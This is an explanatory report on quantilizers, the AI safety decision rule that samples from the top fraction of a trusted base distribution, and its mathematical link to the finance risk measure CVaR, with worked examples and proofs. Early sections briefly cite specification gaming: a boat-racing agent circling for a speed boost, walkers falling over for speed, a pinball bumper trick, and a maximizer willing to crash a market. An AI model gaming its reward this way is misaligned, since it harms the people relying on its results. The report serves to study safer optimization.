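# Quantilizer cost bounds and CVaR: the shared limit on density ratios

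## What is a quantilizer, and what is CVaR?

A quantilizer is a decision rule for an artificial agent. The agent considers the actions that a trusted source, such as a human professional, might take, keeps the best-scoring fraction, and picks one of those at random instead of taking the highest-scoring action it can find. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is a risk measure from finance that gives the average loss over the worst few per cent of cases. Quantilizers come from AI safety research in 2015 and 2016, and CVaR from work on investment portfolios some fifteen years earlier. Both depend on the same form of limit on how much more likely one probability distribution can make an outcome than another does.

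### An agent with an incomplete goal

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described quantilizers in "Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization", a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society. She started from the usual model of an ideal agent, the expected utility maximizer, which assigns a number to every outcome and takes the action with the highest expected number. That works if the numbers cover everything people care about. Her abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper*, gives the example of a maximizer that is tasked with winning money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

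The agent's score doesn't count the crash. Suppose one trading strategy earns 100.0 and leaves the market intact, while another earns 100.1 and brings the market down. The maximizer takes the second, and would do so even if the crash were a thousand times worse. Much simpler systems already behave this way. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several cases, including a program that learned to circle endlessly in a boat-racing game to hit one speed boost, without finishing the race, and simulated walkers that evolved large legs and reached a high velocity by falling over.

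The agent ranks its actions by a proxy utility U, a score that people give it. The hidden cost c, which is zero or positive, is the harm an action does that U leaves out. The agent knows U but not c. In the trading example, U is profit and c is the damage from a crash. People actually get U(a) − c(a) from an action a. Carey writes the same split as an explicit reward plus an unknown implicit reward, which equals −c.

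It also has a base distribution P, a trusted probability distribution over actions. Taylor suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, and Carey takes P from human demonstrations of the task. For the trading agent, P might be a model of what competent traders do on an ordinary day. P doesn't directly measure hidden costs, but if these traders rarely crash markets, actions that crash markets have low probability under P.

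Let Q be any other distribution over the same actions, such as the one an agent follows. The density ratio at an action a is Q(a)/P(a), which is how many times as likely a is under Q as under P. A ratio of 1 means the action is equally likely under both, and a ratio of 0 means it has probability zero under Q. The ratio is usually written dQ/dP, which also covers continuous sets of actions, where each action has probability zero and the ratio compares densities.

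### Sampling from the top q-fraction

A q-quantilizer, where 0 < q ≤ 1, samples from P restricted to the top q-fraction of actions by proxy utility U. The fraction is measured by probability under P, not by the number of actions. To find this fraction, we rank the actions from highest U to lowest and add up their probabilities under P until the total reaches q. Every action wholly inside the fraction gets probability P(a)/q, and every action below it gets zero. Dividing by q makes the probabilities sum to 1.

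With a discrete set of actions, the running total usually passes q partway through an action. That boundary action gets the probability left over from the actions above it. Suppose q = 0.1 and the three best actions have probabilities 0.04, 0.03 and 0.08 under P. The first two add up to 0.07, and the third would bring the total to 0.15, so only 0.03 of its 0.08 fits in the slice. The quantilizer therefore plays the first with probability 0.04/0.1 = 0.4, the second with probability 0.03/0.1 = 0.3, and the third with the remaining 0.3. The density ratio is 10 for the first two actions and 0.3/0.08 = 3.75 for the third. When actions tie on U, Carey follows Taylor in ordering them arbitrarily.

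At q = 1 the slice is the whole of P, every density ratio equals 1, and the agent imitates P. As q shrinks, the agent becomes more selective. In the example just given, any q of 0.04 or less puts all the probability on the single best action, so the quantilizer maximizes the score over the support of P, the set of actions to which P gives some probability. An action with P(a) = 0 has zero probability for every q, even if it has the highest score, whereas an ordinary maximizer would take it.

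This is why Taylor describes a quantilizer with a human base distribution as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. U pulls the agent towards better results than a human would usually get, and P keeps it near things a human might do. Suppose a bizarre plan, such as curing patients' cancer in a way that kills them with another disease (a variant of one of MIRI's cases), has a one-in-a-million chance under P. A 0.01-quantilizer can raise that chance to at most one in ten thousand, even if the plan has the highest score.

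The same arithmetic answers an objection to an older idea, satisficing, in which an agent accepts any action that is good enough. A satisficer might build a maximizer, since that is a good way to clear a threshold. The probability that a quantilizer does so is limited by the probability of that action under its base distribution P. *Quantilization*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum for AI alignment, nevertheless describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The definition assumes that someone can write down a P they trust, which is a strong assumption.

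Suppose there are 1,000 actions, each with probability 1/1,000 under P, and q = 0.01. The top one per cent of the probability is then exactly ten actions, so no action has to be split at the boundary. The quantilizer chooses among the ten actions with the highest proxy utility, each with probability 1/10. Its density ratio relative to P is 100 on those ten and 0 on the other 990.

The actions also have hidden costs, invented for this example. One action causes a crash and costs 500. Four cause serious damage and cost 50 each, 45 cause small harms and cost 2 each, and the remaining 950 cost nothing. The total over all 1,000 actions is 500 + 200 + 90 = 790, so an agent that imitates P has an expected hidden cost of 0.79. The agent cannot see these costs, and its ten best actions by U may or may not include the crash.

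### The mean of the worst cases

CVaR at level q is the mean of the largest q-fraction of a quantity under P. In the example, the CVaR of the hidden cost at q = 0.01 is the average cost of the ten most costly actions. These are the crash, the four serious cases and five of the small harms. Their costs sum to 500 + 200 + 10 = 710, so the CVaR is 71. The quantilizer also uses ten of the thousand actions, but it selects them by proxy utility rather than by cost.

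Finance already used a related number, value-at-risk (VaR), which is the loss quantile at the edge of the slice. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) describe VaR as the minimum loss in the worst A per cent of cases and CVaR, which they call expected shortfall, as the expected loss in those cases. In the example, VaR is 2, the smallest cost among the worst ten. If the cost of the crash rises from 500 to 5,000, VaR is still 2, but CVaR rises from 71 to 521.

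VaR has a second defect, which Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, had exposed by asking what a sensible measure of risk must satisfy. They proposed four properties and called the measures that have them coherent. Put in terms of losses, the properties run as follows:

- if one position never loses more than another, its risk is no higher;
- doubling a position doubles its risk, and likewise for any other positive multiple;
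- adding a certain loss of 5 adds 5 to the risk;
- the risk of two positions held together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

VaR fails the last of these. For example, two independent loans might each lose 100 with probability 0.8 per cent and otherwise nothing. Each loan's chance of a loss is below one per cent, so its VaR at the one per cent level is 0. The chance that at least one defaults is about 1.6 per cent, so the VaR of the pair is 100, more than the sum of the separate VaRs. CVaR at the same level is 80 for each loan and about 100.6 for the pair, well below the sum of 160, as one would expect from diversification.

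Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999, in print 2000) made CVaR a practical tool. It credited earlier measures of the same kind in stochastic programming and added a way to compute CVaR without finding the quantile first. CVaR is the minimum, over all thresholds t, of t plus 1/q times the expected amount by which the loss exceeds t. In the running example the best t is 2. The crash exceeds it by 498 and the four serious cases by 48 each, for a total of 690, or an average of 0.69 over the thousand actions. CVaR is therefore 2 + 100 × 0.69 = 71, the same figure as before. The expression is convex in t, and jointly convex in t and a portfolio's holdings when the losses are convex in those holdings, so ordinary optimization software can minimize CVaR directly.

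That first treatment assumed continuous losses. In a finite list, many outcomes can share the value at the edge of the slice, so the definition has to count only part of their probability, as the quantilizer does with its boundary action. In the example, 45 actions have a cost of 2, and only five of them fit among the worst ten. Averaging every action at or above the edge gives 790/50 = 15.8, while averaging only those strictly above it gives 700/5 = 140. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) splits the probability at the edge so that the slice has exactly the size q, which gives 710/10 = 71. The paper shows that CVaR with this split is coherent and that the two cruder averages are not.

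Papers on CVaR use different notation for the same worst 1% of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev define VaR as the amount that the loss will not exceed with a given probability, such as 0.99, and label CVaR with the same number. Acerbi and Tasche label CVaR by the share of bad cases, 0.01. They also count profits as positive, so their bad tail is the lower one, and a minus sign turns it into a loss.

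In this report, q is the share in the upper tail, so CVaR at level 0.01 corresponds to level 0.99 in Rockafellar and Uryasev's convention. In the running example, entering 0.01 as a confidence level would average over the worst 99 per cent of actions and lower the result from 71 to about 0.8.

CVaR also goes by other names. Rockafellar and Royset (2015), in *Superquantile/CVaR Risk Measures*, prefer "superquantile" because it isn't tied to finance, and note that other authors use "average value-at-risk". "Tail VaR" and "mean shortfall" sometimes mean CVaR and sometimes one of the cruder averages.

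### Two facts about the number 1/q

Taylor showed that a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. In symbols, E_Q[c] ≤ E_P[c]/q, where E is the expected value under the distribution in the subscript. The bound follows from the density ratio, which never exceeds 1/q for a q-quantilizer. It holds for every hidden cost that is never negative, so we can use it without knowing c. For the thousand actions above, imitation has an average hidden cost of 0.79, so a 0.01-quantilizer's average is at most 79, whichever ten actions U favours.

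In finance, CVaR at level q is a worst-case expectation, the largest expected loss under any distribution Q whose density ratio to P never exceeds 1/q. Rockafellar and Royset state this for a general probability space, with ratios between 0 and 1/(1 − α), where α is the confidence level. They call the set of permitted ratios a risk envelope. With 1,000 equally likely actions and q = 0.01, the permitted distributions are those that give no action a probability above 1/10. The highest expected hidden cost among them is 71.

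## How do the two share one set of distributions, and how tight is the 1/q bound?

The bounded-ratio set contains every distribution Q whose density ratio to P never exceeds 1/q. For a finite list of actions, Q belongs to the set if the probability it gives each action a is at most P(a)/q. P is always a member, because its ratio to itself is 1 everywhere. At q = 1 it is the only member, because no action can become more likely and the probabilities must still sum to 1. The set grows as q falls. Once q is no larger than the smallest nonzero probability under P, the set contains every distribution over P's support.

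The q-quantilizer also belongs to the set. Only its boundary action needs checking, which Carey does in a short proof. The actions above the boundary have a total probability of at most q under P, and adding the boundary action brings the total to at least q. The quantilizer therefore uses at most the boundary action's full probability under P before dividing by q, so the ratio there is at most 1/q.

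### Filling from the top

Let X be any number that depends on the action, such as its hidden cost or proxy utility. To find the member of the set with the largest expected X, start with the action where X is highest and give it as much probability as the cap allows, which is P(a)/q. Do the same for the next highest, and continue until the probabilities sum to 1. The last action to receive probability gets only what is left.

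*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) treats this as a knapsack problem in which the packer may take fractions of items. The packer takes as much as possible of the item with the most value per unit of weight, then of the next best, until the bag is full. Here the bag holds a total probability of 1, and the available amount of each item a is P(a)/q.

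Call the resulting distribution Q*, and let t be the value of X at the last action that received probability. To see that no other member Q has a larger expected X, compare the two directly. Both distributions sum to 1, so subtracting t from X lowers both expectations by t and leaves their difference unchanged:

E_Q*[X] − E_Q[X] = Σ (Q*(a) − Q(a)) × (X(a) − t)

No term in this sum is negative. Where X(a) is above t, Q*(a) equals the cap, so Q*(a) − Q(a) is at least zero. Where X(a) is below t, Q*(a) is zero, so neither factor is positive and their product is at least zero. Where X(a) equals t, the term is zero.

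The largest expectation is therefore E_Q*[X], which is CVaR at level q. Q* gives weight P(a)/q to the actions in the top q-fraction of X, with a partial weight for the action at the edge. Its expected X is the sum of P(a) × X(a) over that fraction, divided by q, which is the mean of X over that fraction. In the example with 1,000 actions and q = 0.01, Q* gives probability 1/10 each to the crash, the four serious cases and five of the small harms, so the expected cost is 50 + 20 + 1 = 71.

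The same sum shows that another member Q of the set matches Q* only if every term is zero. Q must therefore give the full cap to every action with X above t and nothing to any action with X below t. At t itself, it may divide the remaining probability in any way that respects the cap. Rockafellar and Royset prove for general probability spaces that these are the only members that match Q*. In the example, the crash and the four serious cases must each have probability 1/10, and the remaining 1/2 can be divided among the 45 small harms in any way that gives none of them more than 1/10.

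### Approaching the same number from above

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which expresses CVaR as a minimum over thresholds, follows from the cap as well. Write (X − t)+ for the amount by which X exceeds t, or 0 if it doesn't. For any threshold t and any member Q of the bounded-ratio set,

E_Q[X] ≤ t + E_Q[(X − t)+] ≤ t + E_P[(X − t)+]/q

The left-hand inequality holds because X is never larger than t + (X − t)+. The right-hand one holds because (X − t)+ is never negative and no action is more than 1/q times as likely under Q as under P. Every threshold t therefore gives an upper bound on the expected value of X under every distribution Q in the set.

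The ceiling is exact when t is the edge of the top q-fraction and Q is Q*. Q* puts no probability on actions with X below t, so nothing is lost on the left. It also gives the full ratio of 1/q to everything above t, so nothing is lost on the right. Hence

CVaR = max over Q of E_Q[X] = min over t of t + E_P[(X − t)+]/q

Gotoh and colleagues give both forms and show that they are equal by duality, which links a maximization problem of this kind to a matching minimization problem.

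With the two forms, we can bound a CVaR from above and below without calculating it exactly. In the running example, a threshold of 1 gives an upper bound of 1 + 100 × 0.74 = 75. A distribution that gives probability 1/10 each to the crash, the four serious cases and five harmless actions has an expected cost of 70, so the CVaR must lie between 70 and 75.

Any coherent risk measure that also meets a technical continuity condition equals the largest expected loss over some set of distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of methods for choosing well under the least favourable of several probability distributions, traces this general theorem to Artzner and colleagues and to later work by Delbaen. In Rockafellar and Royset's version, each such measure has exactly one closed convex set. For CVaR at level q, that set is the bounded-ratio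 set, so a quantilizer's cap on density ratios and the definition of CVaR determine the same distributions.

The worst-case form also gives a quick proof that CVaR has the property VaR lacked in the two-loan example. Under any distribution Q in the set, the expected loss of two positions together is the sum of their expected losses. Each of those is at most its maximum over the set, which is that position's CVaR. The CVaR of the pair is therefore at most the sum of the two CVaRs.

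### The quantilizer as a worst case

When X is the proxy utility U, the q-quantilizer is the distribution Q*, because it assigns probability from the top down in order of proxy utility. It therefore has the highest expected proxy utility of any distribution in the bounded-ratio set, which is the core of Taylor's result that no other strategy with the same cost guarantee has higher expected proxy utility. Its expected proxy utility equals the CVaR of U under P at level q.

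Suppose the values of U were losses, such as the claims an insurer would pay in different scenarios. To calculate their CVaR, an analyst would shift probability towards the largest claims, raising each scenario's probability to at most 1/q times its original value, and would call the result the worst case. The quantilizer samples its action from this same distribution. The calculation is identical even though the insurer wants U to be low and the agent wants it to be high.

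We can check the minimization formula on the earlier example with a boundary action. In that example, q was 0.1, and the three best actions had probabilities 0.04, 0.03 and 0.08 under P and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 under the quantilizer. Suppose their proxy utilities are 12, 10 and 6, and every other action scores less than 6. The quantilizer's expected proxy utility is then 4.8 + 3 + 1.8 = 9.6. The minimization formula with t = 6 also gives 6 + (0.04 × 6 + 0.03 × 4)/0.1 = 9.6.

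Known facts about CVaR therefore describe how much a quantilizer gains by being more selective. If U is normally distributed under P, the quantilizer's expected score is about 1.75 standard deviations above the human average at q = 0.1, 2.67 at q = 0.01 and 3.37 at q = 0.001. Each tenfold cut in q adds less than one standard deviation to the expected score but raises the limit on hidden cost tenfold. Selection gains more when the tails are heavier, but Rockafellar and Royset give a limit for any quantity with a finite standard deviation: its CVaR is at most the mean plus the standard deviation divided by √q. A hundredfold cut in q raises this limit on the gain in U tenfold and the 1/q limit on cost a hundredfold.

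When q is close to 1, the gain comes from the bottom of the distribution instead. Gotoh and colleagues calculate that as the cap on the ratio first rises above 1, the largest expectation grows at a rate equal to the mean of X minus its minimum. A quantilizer that selects mildly therefore gains by dropping the lowest-scoring actions. If people average 50 points and the worst one per cent of their actions score 0, a 0.99-quantilizer leaves those actions out and averages 50/0.99, or about 50.5.

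When actions tie in U, every way of dividing the remaining probability among them gives the same expected proxy utility, but the choice can change the hidden cost. Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 actions and q = 0.01, five actions score highest and the next twenty tie. Breaking the tie with an arbitrary order gives five of the twenty a probability of 1/10 each. Rockafellar and Royset build their later proofs on a maximizer that spreads the leftover probability over tied outcomes in proportion to P, which here gives each of the twenty a probability of 1/40 and a density ratio of 25. Both rules respect the cap. If one of the twenty is the crash, with its cost of 500, the proportional rule adds 12.5 to the expected cost, and the arbitrary order adds either 50 or nothing. If all actions tie, the proportional rule reproduces P, while the arbitrary order puts all the probability on ten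 arbitrarily chosen actions.

When the number of actions is finite, every corner of the bounded-ratio set, meaning a member that is not a mixture of other members, is a quantilizer for some proxy utility. Suppose a member gives two actions probabilities strictly between zero and their caps. We can move a little probability from the first action to the second, or the same amount from the second to the first, and stay inside the set both times. The member is then the midpoint of two others, so it is not a corner. A corner therefore has at most one action with a probability strictly between zero and its cap, and every other action gets either its full cap or zero. A quantilizer produces this distribution when its proxy utility ranks the actions at their caps first, the one in between next and the rest last.

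Every member of a set like this is a mixture of its corners, so the bounded-ratio set consists of all mixtures of q-quantilizers that share the base distribution P and differ in U. For example, a distribution that gives 1/20 to each of twenty actions is an even mixture of two 0.01-quantilizers, each uniform over a different ten of those actions. Therefore, for any hidden cost, some proxy utility, possibly a perverse one, gives a quantilizer the highest expected cost in the set.

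### From the quantilizer's cost to the 1/q bound

The hidden cost c can now take the place of X. The quantilizer belongs to the bounded-ratio set, and the CVaR of c is the largest expected cost of any member, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most the CVaR of c. The CVaR of c is in turn at most E_P[c]/q, which we can read off the minimization formula by setting the threshold to t = 0. Because c is never negative, (c − 0)+ is simply c, and the formula gives 0 + E_P[c]/q. Writing Q now for the quantilizer's distribution, the whole chain is

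E_Q[c] ≤ CVaR of c at level q ≤ E_P[c]/q

Taylor's 1/q bound is thus the ceiling at the threshold t = 0, and CVaR is the lowest ceiling over all thresholds. In the running example, t = 0 gives 79. Raising t by 1 adds 1 to the ceiling but removes 1 from the excess of each of the 50 costly actions, which lowers the ceiling by 100 × 0.05 = 5. The ceiling therefore falls by 4 per unit, from 79 to 71, until t reaches 2 and the small harms no longer exceed the threshold. The step from CVaR to E_P[c]/q depends on costs being zero or positive, because a hidden benefit outside the slice would lower the mean without lowering the tail.

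The quantilizer's expected cost equals the CVaR of c when its slice is also a top slice by cost. It must give the full cap to every action whose cost is above the VaR of c and nothing to any action whose cost is below the VaR. The order inside the slice doesn't matter, so U only has to put the actions with the highest costs at the top.

The CVaR of c equals E_P[c]/q when the cost is zero outside a set of probability at most q, because the worst q-fraction of cases then contains all of the cost. If the cost is positive on a set of probability greater than q, some of it lies outside the worst q-fraction, and CVaR is strictly smaller than E_P[c]/q.

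A single expression covers the whole distance from the quantilizer's cost to the 1/q bound:

E_P[c]/q − E_Q[c] = Σ (P(a)/q − Q(a)) × c(a)

Each term is zero or positive, so the quantilizer reaches the 1/q bound only if every action with a positive cost has a density ratio of exactly 1/q, which means that all the costly actions fit wholly inside its slice. That can't happen in the running example, because 50 actions have a cost and the slice holds ten. If U puts the crash and nine harmless actions on top, the expected cost is 50, which is 29 below the bound of 79. Of that gap, 8 is the difference between the bound and the CVaR, and it comes from the 40 small harms left out even when the slice holds the ten costliest actions. The other 21 comes from the four serious cases and five small harms that would fit in the slice but that U ranks lower.

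If U were unrelated to cost, so that the ten actions were in effect a random choice, the expected cost would average 0.79, the same as for imitation. It is higher when U tends to rank costly actions highly. An incomplete score can easily do this, because an action that does well by ignoring what the score omits will rank high on it. Carey designed a pinball task around such a case. The proxy is the in-game score, and the hidden cost grows with the time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers, a known trick for earning points. The CVaR of c is the right upper bound on expected cost for someone who knows how large and how common the hidden costs are but knows nothing about how U ranks them.

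### Three ways to spread the same cost

The gap between CVaR and the 1/q bound depends on how the cost is distributed under P. The example still has 1,000 equally likely actions and q = 0.01, and the mean hidden cost is fixed at 1, so the costs of all actions add up to 1,000.

| Hidden cost | Probability of any cost under P | CVaR | 1/q bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 on one action | 0.1% | 100 | 100 |
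| 20 on each of fifty actions | 5% | 20 | 100 |
| 1 on every action | 100% | 1 | 100 |

The worst ten actions have total costs of 1,000, 200 and 10 in the three cases, and dividing by ten gives CVaRs of 100, 20 and 1. The 1/q bound is 100 in all three because it depends only on the mean.

If one action carries the whole cost, a quantilizer's expected cost is 100 when U ranks that action in the top ten and 0 otherwise. If the cost is split evenly over fifty actions, the expected cost ranges from 0 to 20 in steps of 2, depending on U. If every action has a cost of 1, the expected cost is 1 whatever U is, so the bound of 100 is 100 times the actual value.

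In these cases, the cost is the same size on a share s of the probability and zero elsewhere. If the mean cost is m, the CVaR is m divided by the larger of s and q, so the 1/q bound is exact when s is at most q. Ten actions with a cost of 100 each would also give a CVaR of 100, since their share is exactly 0.01.

For a given cost, the bound is tight when q is large and loosens as q shrinks. In the running example, actions with nonzero cost have 5 per cent of the probability. The CVaR and the bound are both 7.9 at q = 0.1 and both 15.8 at q = 0.05. At q = 0.01 the CVaR is 71 and the bound is 79, and at q = 0.001 they are 500 and 790. For smaller q, the CVaR stays at 500, the cost of the worst action, while the bound keeps growing, reaching 7,900 at q = 0.0001.

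### What the tighter limit needs

If the base distribution's expected hidden cost is at most k, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most k/q. To use this 1/q bound, people need to know only k, the cost budget. They don't need to know which actions cause harm, how harmful the worst one is or how the harm is spread.

The CVaR bound requires knowing how large the costs are in the worst q-fraction of cases under P, but not the cost of each action. For example, accident records for a group of human traders might show that one trading day in a thousand ends in a loss of a certain size to other people, without showing which strategies were responsible. That would be enough for the CVaR. Anyone who knew the cost of each action could do better than either bound by subtracting it from U.

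Partial knowledge of the costs also helps. If no action can cost more than M, the expected cost can't exceed M, so the limit becomes the smaller of M and k/q. With a mean cost of 1, a known maximum of 20 lowers the limit from 100 to 20. Knowing the standard deviation can also help, through Rockafellar and Royset's inequality. When every action costs 1, the standard deviation is 0 and the inequality gives the exact answer, 1. For the fifty actions that cost 20, the standard deviation is about 4.4 and the limit is about 45, which is less than 100 but more than twice the CVaR. For the single action that costs 1,000, the standard deviation is about 31.6 and the limit is 317, which is worse than the 1/q bound.

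The tighter limit is also easier to get badly wrong. Suppose people believe that each of 1,000 actions has a cost of 1, but one actually has a cost of 1,000. Correcting the mistake raises the mean from 1 to about 2, which doubles the 1/q bound from 100 to about 200. It raises the CVaR about a hundredfold, from 1 to (1,000 + 9)/10, or about 101. Even with the mistaken mean, the 1/q bound is roughly the right size, because it already assumes that the cost is as concentrated as it can be.

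### Catastrophes as events

For some harms, a number for the cost is hard to defend, and it is more natural to ask how likely they are. Let e be the probability under P of choosing an action that causes a catastrophe. Set the cost to 1 for those actions and 0 for all others. The expected cost under any distribution is then the probability of a catastrophe, and the 1/q bound becomes

probability of catastrophe under the quantilizer ≤ e/q

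The bound doesn't depend on the size of the catastrophe, so it holds even for a harm too large to be given a finite number. The actual probability reaches the bound, e/q, when U ranks all the catastrophic actions inside the top q-fraction.

The CVaR of this cost is e/q when e is at most q, and 1 when e is larger. Once e reaches q, the bound e/q is at least 1, so it no longer limits the probability of catastrophe, and catastrophic actions could fill the entire slice. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the bound therefore guarantees nothing if the base distribution is safe 99 per cent of the time. If the base distribution is safe 99.9 per cent of the time, the bound guarantees only that the agent is safe at least 90 per cent of the time.

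Keeping the probability of catastrophe below a target d requires q of at least e/d. With e = 0.000001 and a target of 0.001, q can be as small as 0.001. With e = 0.0001 and the same target, q can't go below 0.1, which in the normal case above limits the gain to 1.75 standard deviations. If e is larger than the target, no value of q is enough, because even pure imitation (q = 1) exceeds the target.

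Often an action only makes a catastrophe more or less likely. The bound still holds if c(a) is the probability of a catastrophe after action a and e is the average of c under P. Suppose every action under P has a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, perhaps because the agent can't affect the danger. For a 0.01-quantilizer, e/q is then 2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The true probability is 2 per cent whatever U is, and so is the CVaR of c.

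## Why cap the density ratio when the hidden cost is unknown?

A cap on density ratios limits the damage from an incomplete score, but other rules might too, such as having the agent avoid rare actions or giving it a bonus for likely ones. The case for the cap is that it follows from a game between the agent and an imaginary opponent when people can state only a cost budget k for the hidden cost.

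### A game against the worst cost

The agent first chooses a distribution Q over actions. An adversary sees Q and assigns a hidden cost c to each action. Costs cannot be negative, and their mean under P cannot exceed k. The agent receives E_Q[U] − E_Q[c], so U and c must be in the same units. The guaranteed value of Q is the agent's payoff under the most damaging c allowed, so the agent receives at least that much whenever the real hidden cost meets the same constraints.

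The adversary stands for every cost function that fits what people know, so a guarantee against it covers all of them, even if no real adversary exists. Carey, who sets up the game in this way, justifies the budget by assuming that a good teacher may leave something out of the score only if they demonstrate it. The traders in the earlier example do this by rarely crashing markets.

People can also try to measure the budget k. Let V(a) be the full value of an action to them, and let the hidden cost be the amount by which U(a) overstates V(a), or 0 if it doesn't. Then k is the average overstatement under P. A trading firm could take a few hundred ordinary trades from its records, work out what each one did for everyone affected, and compare that with the recorded profit. A small k means only that the proxy doesn't overstate value much, on average, for the things people normally do, and it may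 be badly wrong elsewhere.

An agent with a probability for each possible cost function wouldn't need the game. It could subtract the expected hidden cost from U and take the best action, with no randomness. *AISC team report: Soft optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, makes the same point, that maximizing expected utility is always optimal given well-calibrated beliefs about what people value. But the best action can be very sensitive to those beliefs. In the trading example, the strategy that brings down the market earns 0.1 more than the safe one. Suppose a crash costs 1,000 and the agent is unsure whether the strategy causes one. The extra profit is worth the risk if the probability of a crash is below 1 in 10,000. An agent that puts it at 1 in 20,000 always takes the risky strategy, and an agent that puts it at 1 in 5,000 never does. Few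 people could defend one of these figures against the other, and the game requires only k, not a probability for each cost function.

The adversary sees Q but not the action the agent draws. If it could wait for the draw, it would put the whole budget on that action, and randomizing would not help the agent. With 1,000 equally likely actions, a maximizer, a quantilizer and an imitator would all incur a cost of 1,000k. Most hidden costs are facts about the world that don't depend on the draw, so it makes sense to have the adversary choose before it.

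### Where the adversary puts the cost

Let R be the largest density ratio of Q to P. For any cost within the budget,

E_Q[c] = Σ P(a) × (Q(a)/P(a)) × c(a) ≤ R × E_P[c] ≤ R × k

The adversary can reach this limit. It picks an action a* with the largest density ratio, R, and assigns it a cost of k/P(a*) and every other action a cost of zero. The mean cost under P is then exactly k, and the mean cost under Q is Q(a*) × k/P(a*) = R × k. The worst expected hidden cost is therefore k times the largest density ratio.

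With 1,000 equally likely actions and a budget of 0.79, the adversary can put a cost of 790 on one action. If it chooses the action a maximizer takes, the maximizer's expected cost is 790. If it chooses any of the ten actions a 0.01-quantilizer samples from, the quantilizer's expected cost is 79. An imitator's expected cost is 0.79 whichever action the adversary chooses.

The same rule gives the worst hidden cost of other kinds of agent. Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) considers any agent that multiplies each P(a) by a weight for that action, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The agent's largest density ratio is its largest weight divided by the mean weight under P. Gillen calls the inverse of this ratio q, and it equals the quantilizer's q when the weights are 1 inside the slice and 0 outside it. For example, an agent that gives double weight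 to the better half of its actions has a largest weight of 2 and a mean weight of 1.5. Its q is 0.75, so its worst hidden cost is a third higher than an imitator's.

Suppose Q gives some probability to an action a with P(a) = 0. A cost on that action adds nothing to the mean under P, so the adversary can make it as large as it likes, even with a budget of zero. If the agent takes the action one time in a million, a cost of a trillion adds a million to the expected cost under Q. The adversary can always choose a larger cost, so no finite guarantee is possible. Human behaviour provides no evidence about an action that humans never take, so a quantilizer must give it zero probability, however high its score.

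### Why the best agent is a quantilizer

The guaranteed value of Q is now E_Q[U] − k × R. We can compare any Q with a finite R to the quantilizer with q = 1/R. The quantilizer's density ratios never exceed R, so its worst hidden cost is no higher than Q's. Its expected U is at least as high as Q's, because filling from the top gives the highest expected U of any distribution under the same cap. So for every agent there is a quantilizer with at least as good a guarantee, which is Taylor's optimality result. Carey's proof uses the same two steps.

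Two policies with the same largest density ratio can have very different expected scores. Suppose people choose uniformly among 1,000 actions with scores of 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. An agent that imitates people 99 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the best action plays that action with probability 0.01099 instead of 0.001. Its largest ratio is therefore 10.99, its worst hidden cost is almost 11 times k, and its expected score is only about 0.51. The quantilizer with the same largest ratio samples from the top 9.1 per cent of actions and has an expected score of about 0.955.

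Capping the density ratio is also the only way to guarantee the 1/q bound. Suppose people require the agent's expected hidden cost to be at most 1/q times that of P for every non-negative cost. If the agent made even one action more than 1/q times as likely as P does, a cost on that action alone would violate the requirement. The requirement and the cap are equivalent. This assumes that costs are never negative, and Carey proves different guarantees for omitted effects that can also be benefits.

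### The price of selecting harder

The max-divergence of Q from P is the logarithm of the largest density ratio, so the guaranteed value can also take the form

E_Q[U] − k × exp(max-divergence of Q from P)

An agent that maximizes this expression doesn't need to be given q or a definition of a slice. The best distribution it can choose is a quantilizer, and k determines how selective that quantilizer is. The largest ratio is never less than 1, so the penalty is never less than k, which is the penalty for an imitator. The expression also applies to problems with many steps, but the best policy there is no longer a simple top slice.

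The worst hidden cost grows exponentially with optimization power. Gillen points out that the logarithm of 1/q matches a common measure of this power, the number of times an agent halves its set of options. Each halving of q adds the same amount to the max-divergence but doubles the worst hidden cost. A 0.001-quantilizer makes about ten halvings, which multiply the worst cost by about 1,000.

### How to choose q

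People who can name the highest expected hidden cost they would accept can set q to k divided by that limit, as they would for a target probability of catastrophe. Gillen objects that people generally don't know how much cost is too much. The game doesn't require a limit, because it weighs the cost directly against the gain in U.

A quantilizer's expected U is the CVaR of U at level q, so its guaranteed value is

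CVaR of U at level q − k/q

The guaranteed value is the sum of P(a) × U(a) over the slice, minus the fixed deduction k, all divided by q. Widening the slice to include the next-best action raises this value as long as the action's score is above it. The agent should therefore widen the slice until the next score is no higher than the guaranteed value. At the best q, the guaranteed value equals the slice's threshold t.

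The threshold formula for CVaR shows how to find t. It turns the guaranteed value into

t + (E_P[(U − t)+] − k)/q

which equals t when E_P[(U − t)+] = k. So people look for the threshold that scores exceed by k on average, counting scores below the threshold as an excess of zero. The best q is then the probability under P of a score above t. If several actions score exactly t, including some or all of them makes no difference to the guarantee.

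No other agent can guarantee more. To see this, let the adversary give every action that scores above t a hidden cost of U(a) − t. The average of these costs under P is E_P[(U − t)+], which is exactly the budget. Every action above t is now worth t to people, and every other action is worth its own score, which is t or less. Whatever the agent does, it ends up with at most t. (Actions outside the support can have the same cost for free.)

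Suppose U is uniform on [0, 1] under P and k = 0.02. The top q-fraction begins at t = 1 − q, and the average excess over t is q × q/2. Setting q²/2 = 0.02 gives q = 0.2 and t = 0.8. The top fifth of scores averages 0.9 and the worst hidden cost is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1, so the guarantee is 0.8, equal to t. An imitator's guarantee is only 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48.

| q | Expected U | Worst hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
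|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
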